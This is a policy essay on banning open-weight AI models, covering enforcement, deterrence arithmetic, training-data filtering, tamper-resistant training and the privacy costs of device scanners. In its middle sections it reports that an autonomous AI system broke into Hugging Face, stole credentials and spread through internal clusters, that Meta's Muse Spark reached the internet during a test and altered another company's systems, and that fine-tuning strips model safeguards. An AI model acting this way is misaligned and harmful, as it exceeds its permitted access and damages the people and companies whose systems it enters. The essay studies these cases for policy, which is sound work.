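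Police may also find models on devices seized for other reasons. They arrest about 1,000 people a month in England and Wales for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report. An examiner who has the computer can spend days on a single model. Training pictures, saved images and notes on the same disk may show what somebody adapted the model for, which a scanner could not establish from the weights alone.

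Customs officers at the border can already make travellers hand over a phone or laptop, but cannot make them unlock it. The Act also lets an officer require a traveller to unlock a device if the officer reasonably suspects that it contains child sexual abuse material. Refusing without reasonable cause is an offence and can lead to arrest and a full forensic copy of the device. The Home Office's factsheet, published in May, gives no date for the power to begin.

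The officer's scan takes about 15 seconds and compares files with the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of known images from police investigations. The scan does not download the files or look for anything else. In trials, about 80% of the travellers asked agreed to an examination. Officers examined 44 devices and got useful intelligence from 70% of them, or about 31. The Home Office does not explain how officers chose whom to ask, so the result cannot be applied to travellers in general.

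A scan of this kind would miss a generator on a device with no known images. Adding the hashes of known models to the database would catch only unaltered copies. For now, the border power is more likely to uncover models indirectly, when a match with a known image leads to a full examination.

### Prosecutions so far

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted simply for having a model, and the known cases concern images. In October 2024 an English court sentenced a man from Bolton to 18 years for offences that included using software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold. He came to police attention after offering images to an undercover officer online. In February 2025 the European police agency Europol announced 25 arrests linked to a site where a Danish suspect had sold access to AI-generated images.

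A Wisconsin case shows a legal obstacle to possession laws in the United States. In 2024, after Instagram reported a man's account, prosecutors charged him with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a teenager. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images but let the others continue. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 Supreme Court ruling that a state could not punish someone for having obscene material in his own home. The government appealed. The Supreme Court has allowed bans on possessing images of real children, but no such precedent would support a law against keeping a general AI model at home.

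### What a small chance of punishment deters

A simple calculation, in the style the economist Gary Becker introduced in 1968, multiplies the sentence by the chance of receiving it. As an illustration, suppose a person who keeps a prohibited model has a 0.1% chance of being caught and sentenced to the full five years:

expected penalty = 0.001 × 5 × 365 days ≈ 1.8 days

Even this overstates the expected penalty, because few offenders receive the maximum. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the NCA's concern that eight in ten people convicted of possessing child abuse images avoid prison. If the same proportion of people convicted of possessing a model avoided prison, the expected penalty would fall to about nine hours.

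Longer sentences could not make up for such a low chance of being caught. To raise the expected penalty to 30 days, Parliament would have to set a sentence of 82 years, or the police would have to catch 1.6% of holders instead of 0.1%. Criminologists have also generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

The 0.1% is invented, and the real chance would differ greatly between people. It would be higher for sellers, who have to advertise and take payments. Gerard Smith, who heads a child abuse investigation unit at West Mercia Police in England, told the Guardian that officers must focus on distributors. The risk also grows the longer someone keeps a model. At 0.1% a year, it would total about 1% over ten years.

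Prison is also only part of the punishment. A person arrested over child abuse images may lose their job, family and friends before any trial. Under section 72, an offender sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to the registration rules for sex offenders. A ban on a general language model would carry much less stigma, at least at first, because few people would think badly of a neighbour for keeping an old chatbot.

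Many people are also more cautious than the arithmetic implies. They would accept a small loss to avoid even a remote chance of prison, and they may lose almost nothing by using a legal model instead. The calculation is more realistic for people who badly want the prohibited model. Someone planning a mass killing already risks life in prison, so another five years would hardly matter. A possession offence could still help, because police could arrest the person on finding the model, before they could prove a plot.

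Businesses have more to lose and find it harder to keep a secret. Suppose 50 employees know that their company runs a banned model, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The company itself could then face prosecution. Since June 2026, an organisation commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits one within the scope of their authority, according to Mondaq's *The UK Crime And Policing Act 2026*. The rule covers heads of technology as well as directors, and having reasonable procedures to prevent the crime is no defence. Most firms would probably delete a listed model at once. If the law were vague about derivatives, many would delete legal models as well.

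## What incomplete enforcement achieves

If a government banned an open model that millions of people had already downloaded, most companies would probably stop using it, many casual users would switch to something else, and a few determined people would keep their copies. How much good this would do depends on which group causes the harm:

fall in harm = sum over all groups of (group's share of the harm × share of the group that stops)

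Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ban stops 95% of companies, 70% of casual users and 5% of determined offenders. If casual users make 80% of the fake nude pictures that come from a banned image generator, and determined offenders make the rest, the number of pictures falls by

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%

If the only people who would use a language model to plan a biological attack are determined offenders, banning the model reduces the risk by just 5%. The ban would also take the model away from 95% of the companies that used it, nearly all of them lawfully.

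### The case for a ban that leaks

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. It says the US government should test all highly capable models, open and closed, and ban those that fail.

A common objection to a US ban is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so it would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, yet many governments have banned guns and, in his view, made people much safer. He argues that anyone who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. In his account, the model would go underground, and ordinary companies would be no more likely to use it than to buy stolen credit cards.

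This argument works well for the largest models, because few private users own a server that can run Kimi K3. It is much weaker for models that fit on a laptop, because people can download them from a Chinese website or over BitTorrent and run them without a cloud company. The comparison with guns is also imperfect. When police seize a gun, there is one fewer in circulation, but deleting one copy of a model does not make the next copy any harder to produce.

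A ban could reduce casual misuse even if some copies remained. The developers in 10a Labs' data seemed to choose whichever model was easiest to install, and a ban on hosting would remove the easiest options. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign companies and servers. He would address this by cooperating with China, and would require safety testing before any model is sold in the United States.

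### Where users go instead

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions push people towards places with less supervision. He expects people to use informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips unless governments offer a legal alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

Some of his evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner. Leaders at 69% of the organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that some employees break workplace bans, but it does not measure how many obey them, because a single disobedient employee, or even the suspicion of one, was enough to put an organisation in the 69%.

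Gomes also worries that authorities would see less of what people do with AI. Authorities would lose little visibility into the use of models on private computers, because nobody supervises it now. They would lose more if customers moved from American cloud companies, which can at least identify them, to foreign companies that don't cooperate with US investigators.

The restrictions of June 2026 provide a partial test of whether restricting some models pushes users to others. A US government order led Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline, and OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music company that had relied on Anthropic's Fable, told Dawn that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative.

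Usage figures are consistent with his view, but they don't show that the order caused developers to switch models. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to Dawn. This shows that many developers switch readily, but most of that period had passed before the order came on June 12. Customers were also moving to open models because closed ones were expensive, and Z.ai released the strong and cheap GLM-5.2 at about the same time as the order.

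The June order also restricted closed models, so it is only indirect evidence of how a ban on open ones would work. If a government banned one open model and left similar ones legal, most users would probably switch to those. The ban would then be useful only if the legal models lacked the dangerous ability.

### What lawful users would lose

On July 22, 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against denying American startups access to foreign open models. They called such a restriction "a tax on intelligence" and cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council. The survey covered founders in Y Combinator's network, so the share among all businesses may differ.

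Prices show how large the tax could be. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a company that had to replace DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 for such work would pay about 45 times as much. It could limit the increase by switching to a permitted open model, if one was good enough.

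Countries without their own AI industry could lose more. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics chips that AI models normally use. For a government elsewhere, a small open model on an ordinary server may be the only way to use AI without sending data abroad.

The best-documented example of what a ban could take away comes from security work. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI system that took many thousands of actions, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

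Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with hosted AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

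When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had carried it out (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). A US ban on Chinese models would therefore have done nothing to stop the attack, but it would have denied Hugging Face the Chinese model it used to investigate.

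The incident is stronger evidence for giving defenders access than for giving everyone access. A ban could exempt security work, and a hosting company could relax its safeguards for verified investigators. Either arrangement would have to be in place before an attack, because a victim can't wait days for approval. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

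### What Nvidia and Anthropic want

In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter against prohibiting open weights. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

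*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026, Microsoft's copy) concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But its signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws that a closed developer might miss. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

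Anthropic does not want a ban either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that it had never advocated one, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against companies that copy closed models by training on their answers at industrial scale, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

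The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a defence would take years. He wants testing before release to settle the question for each model.

Both companies have a financial interest in their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say strict scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

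### What a few months of delay are worth

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared in closed models first. AISI describes the months before an open model catches up as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A measure that lengthened this period could be useful even if it never stopped these abilities from spreading.

The value of extra time depends on how fast defenders work. As a simple illustration, suppose they fix half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. If an equally capable open model appears after t months, then

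share of weaknesses still open = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

| Months until an open model catches up | Software, half fixed every 2 months | Biology, half fixed every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 89% |
| 7 | 9% | 82% |
| 12 | 2% | 71% |

Lengthening the delay from four months to seven would give defenders time to fix almost two-thirds of the remaining software weaknesses but less than a tenth of the biological ones. These figures depend on invented repair rates, but the contrast fits Amodei's concern that biological defences take years.

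The argument also requires that defenders can use the closed model during those months and that attackers can't. Neither is certain. The June order cut off defenders along with everyone else, and hosted models refused to help Hugging Face. Attackers may find ways around a hosted model's safeguards or steal its weights.

The gap between open and closed models is also not guaranteed to last. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether future open models will match those advances. If an open model were the first to gain a dangerous ability, defenders would have no time to prepare.

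A ban on hosting takes effect only after someone has published the weights. It can delay casual users, but a determined attacker may already have a copy. Casual users would face a delay even without a ban, because new abilities take time to reach home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best closed models within a year.

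Developers and their governments can also delay determined attackers by not publishing the weights. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as strong as Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. Alibaba has kept the weights of its latest flagship model private, which is consistent with that.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

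A developer can also make an open model less dangerous before release, without having to monitor its users. The best-tested method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the team searched the documents for technical terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training computation.

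The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of biology relevant to weapons, but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by methods applied after their initial training.

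The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing material when the team put a relevant passage in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may find and use what its developer left out. The questions also tested factual knowledge, not whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

OpenAI got a weaker result with gpt-oss. It reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction apparently had little effect. One likely reason is that halving a dataset leaves plenty of material on each subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried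 to remove the subject altogether.

Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two methods, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When words and phrases were removed, the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned so little medicine that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the training computation. When whole documents were removed, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the leading open models are about a thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

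Someone who has the missing data can still put the knowledge back cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, especially at larger sizes. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the team could restore the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. They estimate the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at

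10 chip-hours × $5 per hour = $50

This estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is already available, but obtaining one may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that their fine-tuning dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects much better against an amateur than against a well-equipped laboratory.

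It also suits some subjects better than others. Casper and colleagues describe it as unproven for harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it. A model that had never seen security flaws would also be less useful for fixing them.

### Modules and training that resists tampering

Developers could avoid some of that loss by keeping the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. For an input x, the layer computes

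output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. The developer could later delete that module from the version it publishes, and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved researchers.

In models with up to 5 billion parameters, the method worked about as well as filtering. A single training run also replaced five, each of which would have left out different subjects. However, the team used only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, to test whether fine-tuning could restore a deleted subject. They expect a better-equipped adversary could recover at least part of a deleted subject.

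Other methods are meant to protect a model after it has learned the dangerous material. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, this stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But the protection soon failed when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a user could remove it by accident. No combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them a passage containing the answer.

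Developers' own tests often overstate how long such protection lasts. Research on these defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open models against a standard set of nine attacks, reports that outside testers have found the best defences last only several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the team's own tests.

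### Testing and releasing in stages

Since safeguards can fail, a developer can measure what its model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In this test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

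A developer can also offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. This lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and fix problems, or cancel the release, while it still controls the only copy. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way in mid-July 2026 and planned to release the weights at the end of the month.

A two-week delay before publishing a model's weights may be too short. Meta made its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 available to the public on July 9, 2026. On August 5 it disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, according to MacCarthy. If Meta had published the weights after two weeks, outsiders would have learned of the incident only when it was too late to withdraw the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

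A longer hosted stage would reveal more problems, but it would also delay the benefits of open weights, and the developer might lose customers. The longer stage would not help much if another company published an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Screening DNA orders

Efforts to prevent biological weapons can also target the supply of synthetic DNA, which someone would normally need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a legitimate laboratory. These checks work the same way whether the buyer used an open model, a closed model or a textbook, and they affect far fewer people than scanning private computers would.

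Screening also has gaps. Some companies don't do it, and some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site. It can't stop someone who already has a dangerous organism. AI design tools may also produce a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks quite different. Screening software that only compares sequences could miss it, much as a list of hashes misses an altered model.

Governments could close some of these gaps by requiring every supplier to screen orders and every maker of DNA-writing machines to build in the same check. Hacking requires no comparable purchase, so defending against it depends more on fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

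## What monitoring private computers would cost in privacy, security and freedom

A scanner for prohibited AI models would affect everyone who owns a computer, because it would have to check every machine to find the few that hold such a model. Most of the loss of privacy, security and freedom would therefore fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, affects only the people who buy synthetic DNA.

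### What a scanner would have to read

A model file can have any name and be in any folder, so a thorough scanner needs permission to read the whole disk. Language models usually take up hundreds of megabytes or more, so the scanner could skip smaller files, including nearly all letters, medical records and photographs. But a LoRA add-on that makes an image generator imitate a real person may be no larger than a short video, so a scanner meant to catch add-ons would have to open far more of people's files. Searching memory for models that are encrypted on disk would expose even more, because memory also holds passwords, open messages and whatever the user is asking the model.

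Defenders of scanning can reply that reading a file is different from reporting it. If the program sends nothing without a match, an owner with no listed model reveals almost nothing. That is a good answer as long as the program does only what its makers say, but an owner can't check this if the code or the list is secret. It also doesn't help owners whose files are wrongly matched, about a million people in the earlier example of a billion computers.

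A log of what people ask their models would reveal much more than a list of files. A government might want one because a file doesn't show what its owner is planning. AI conversations can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships in a way that bank records do not, as de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, points out. Such a log would also be cheap to keep. If someone asks 20 questions a day of 50 words each, at about six bytes a word, a year of questions takes up

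20 × 50 × 365 × 6 bytes ≈ 2.2 MB

That is about the size of one photograph from a phone. A year of questions from a billion people would fit on roughly 100 large hard drives. Surveillance used to need far more labour, and even East Germany kept dossiers on only a little more than a third of its people, according to Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017).

Some people run models at home to avoid such records. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) recommends local models to dissidents because no company or government sees what they ask. For models too large for a home computer, it suggests services that run Kimi K3 inside a trusted execution environment, but warns that users then depend on the provider's security. A compulsory scanner would weaken this protection even if it only looked for files, because dissidents would have to trust whoever ran it.

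### Whether surveillance makes people censor themselves

People sometimes avoid lawful activities because they worry about how it would look to someone watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers can seldom compare the same people with and without surveillance. In June 2013, however, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency (NSA), including its collection of data from large internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but many people learned of it within a few days.

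Penney (2016) examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He studied 48 English articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

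A simple average can't separate a sudden drop from a slow decline, so Penney also fitted two straight lines to the monthly totals:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. The number c measures the sudden change, and d measures how much the monthly trend changed. Penney left the article on Hamas out of his main results because two wars in Gaza had drawn huge numbers of readers to it. Views of the other 47 articles fell at once by about 694,000 a month, or 24%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then began falling by about 26,000 a month.

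Total traffic to English Wikipedia also dropped by 15% that June, which could account for much of the fall. Penney therefore compared the 30 articles people considered most sensitive with others unlikely to worry anyone.

| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | 25% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies | 7% | No |
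| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The comparison supports a chilling effect of between 10% and 25%, but it doesn't rule out every other cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The estimate of the long-term effect is less certain still, because it assumes that readership would otherwise have kept growing.

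Searches changed in a similar way. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker followed 282 Google search terms in 11 countries through 2013. The terms came from the same government list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble. The analysis controlled for differences between terms, countries and weeks, so it measured whether searches for sensitive terms fell relative to the others after June 6.

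After the disclosures, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might cause trouble with a friend. Marthews and Tucker ran the same test on 2012, when there were no disclosures, and found no effect. But they had only Google's index of relative popularity, not the number of searches. Some users may have moved to a more private search engine, though the best known, DuckDuckGo, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

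Newer experiments expose people to surveillance at random, which gives better evidence of cause. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks, some of which described how companies and states collect data. Participants felt less comfortable searching, sharing opinions and disclosing information when they saw these descriptions than when they did not. But people who saw more of them over the whole period were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer, so the effect may be short-lived. The experiment also measured comfort rather than what people did.

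In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Those reminded that the government could see online activity were 3.3 percentage points more likely to avoid politically sensitive questions. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and only 0.9 among the rest. Telling another group that encryption kept their answers confidential made no measurable difference. A government's promise that its scanner would respect privacy might not reassure people either.

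Some studies found a brief effect or none. Penney describes research on Microsoft's Bing in which the change in behaviour faded quickly after the 2013 disclosures. Festic and colleagues list a survey in Hong Kong that found no direct effect of the national security law on political expression on Facebook, although opponents of the government feared the law more. Together, the studies show that surveillance can discourage lawful reading and speech, usually by a modest amount. No one has tested how a scanner for AI models would affect behaviour. It might have less effect than the NSA's programmes if people believed it did not read their conversations, or more if they thought of a model on their own computer as a private notebook.

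### Scanners as a security weakness

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers, sets out the security case against client-side scanning. Anyone who gains control of the scanner has a spying tool already installed on the victim's machine. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee of the company that runs the scanner, or an abusive partner with access to the device. The paper also argues that encrypting a message gives little protection if a program on the phone examines it first.

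Operating systems and antivirus programs already have this kind of access, so a scanner built into one of them would add less risk than a separate program. It would still add some, and a mistake in software at this level can spread very fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It affected only customers who had chosen the product, whereas a compulsory scanner would be on nearly every machine.

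In 2009, the Chinese government ordered manufacturers to supply a filter called Green Dam with every new personal computer from July 1. After about a day of testing, researchers at the University of Michigan found flaws that let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The government postponed the order the day before it was due to begin and later dropped it for home users.

The best-known recent attack on a system built for surveillance took place in US telephone networks. A 1994 US law requires phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies and might have reached their wiretap systems. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had copied some information covered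 by court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its spies the United States was watching. The hackers also stole call records and intercepted some private communications, mostly those of people in government or politics.

The hackers attacked the networks more broadly, so the breach doesn't show that the wiretap law let them in. An earlier case in Greece is more direct evidence. In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on the wiretap function built into Vodafone's equipment and used it to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

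A scanner that reports matches also creates a database worth stealing. HRF describes an unsecured Chinese police system, uncovered by The New York Times, that held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and others, including passport details, addresses and financial data. A scanner that blocked listed files without reporting them would avoid this risk, but it would still need privileged access to every computer and a secure way to update its list.

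### How a search for one thing becomes a search for others

A scanner that compares hashes can search for any known file, whether it contains a model or a political pamphlet. Each banned file is listed as a 32-byte hash, so adding 1,000 pamphlets would take 32 KB and no new software. Abelson and colleagues concluded that only policy would stop a government from extending a scanner for child abuse images to political material.

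A scanner that used only a model fingerprint such as SELF would be harder to repurpose, because it would measure weight matrices, which a document such as a pamphlet doesn't have. But the scanner would need regular updates to keep up with new kinds of model, and an update could change what it looks for.

In 2004 the British phone company BT introduced a system called Cleanfeed to stop its customers from reaching pages with child abuse images. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use it to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films, and in 2011 the court agreed. BT already had suitable technology, which weakened its argument that the order would be a burden. Courts have since ordered internet providers to block many other sites. BT did not build Cleanfeed for this purpose, though some people will think it a good use of the system.

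Other systems went beyond their announced purpose from the start. Officials said Green Dam would protect children from pornography, but its filter also included terms related to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. In 2019 Kazakhstan made people install a certificate that let the state decrypt traffic passing through the country's largest internet provider. Officials called it a security measure. Karpa reports that it mainly targeted social media and communication services and was active for only about three weeks.

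Data can also be used for new purposes after it is collected. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a US advocacy group, cites a Reuters report that a court found the FBI had misused an intelligence database in 278,000 searches. The database holds communications collected under a law that targets foreigners abroad. The improper searches included some for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for donors to a congressional campaign.

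A law could set limits in advance. De Mello Barreto suggests several for systems that monitor AI services, including automatic deletion, a ban on using the data for lesser crimes, independent oversight and a right for users to sue. Apple's plan also had a technical limit, which was to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add entries.

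A list of AI models could be easier to audit than a list of abuse images. Outsiders can't lawfully collect the images to check each hash, but approved auditors could keep a copy of every banned model and confirm that nothing else was on the list. The authorities would have to show them the list, and perhaps give up some of the secrecy that makes evasion harder. Even then, a later government could change the rules. Apple later accepted part of the objection. In a 2023 letter explaining why it had dropped its plan, the company wrote that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

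### Searches without suspicion in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which requires good reason to suspect a crime and must specify what they may search. A scanner on every computer would search people who are not suspected of any crime.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, reviews how courts have applied this rule to companies that look for child abuse images. When Google or Facebook chooses to scan its own service for business reasons, courts have generally treated the scan as a private search. A company that scans because the law requires it to is much more likely to count as an agent of the government. An order requiring Microsoft to search every Windows computer would therefore raise a Fourth Amendment issue, but there might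 be none if Microsoft chose to search them itself.

Courts have differed on whether people give up privacy by accepting a company's terms of service. In 2010 an appeals court found that an email provider's terms did not remove its customers' right to privacy. In 2020 a federal court in California ruled that a man had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his online files by agreeing to its terms. Few people read such terms, and someone who needs an operating system has little choice but to accept them.

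Home computers would have strong legal protection if the government ordered the scan. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that police could not point a heat sensor at a house without a warrant, and in 2014 that they generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. A scanner would examine the contents of a computer inside the home.

Supporters could compare a hash scan to a drug-sniffing dog. In 1983 the Supreme Court said that letting a dog sniff luggage at an airport was not a search, because the sniff revealed only whether the bag contained illegal drugs. A hash scan might reveal even less about innocent people. The comparison works only if possessing the listed model is a crime and the scan is rarely wrong. It is also weaker at home, since the Court held in 2013 that police conducted a search when they brought a drug dog to a suspect's front porch. Compulsory scanning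 of home computers would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, although no court has ruled on such a law.

Lu writes mainly about cloud companies that rent out AI chips. She concludes that a law could require them to report facts they already have, such as a customer's identity and how much computing power the customer used. She relies partly on a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that callers had no right to keep the numbers they dialled private from the police, because they had given those numbers to the phone company. This reasoning applies less clearly to the contents of encrypted files, because customers who encrypt their data and keep the key have shown that they expect privacy, and the company may be unable to read the data.

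To learn what such a customer was training or running, the government would have to make the company build a way around its own encryption. Lu argues that this would also violate the First Amendment, by forcing the company to write code that contradicts its promises to customers. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the case ended without a ruling. Lu's First Amendment argument is less certain than the rest of her case, because courts can treat code mainly as a tool rather than as speech. She accepts that the less information regulators get, the less useful the monitoring becomes.

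Evidence of self-censorship has so far had limited influence on US courts. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* argues that two leading Supreme Court cases treated self-censorship as speculative, and that studies like Penney's should change this. People challenging secret surveillance also struggle to prove that it affected them, a difficulty that the owner of a computer with a compulsory scanner would not have.

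### European limits on general monitoring

EU law bars governments from imposing a general duty on internet services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for illegal activity. The rule dates from 2000 and is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act. The EU's highest court applied it in 2011, ruling that Belgium could not make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music.

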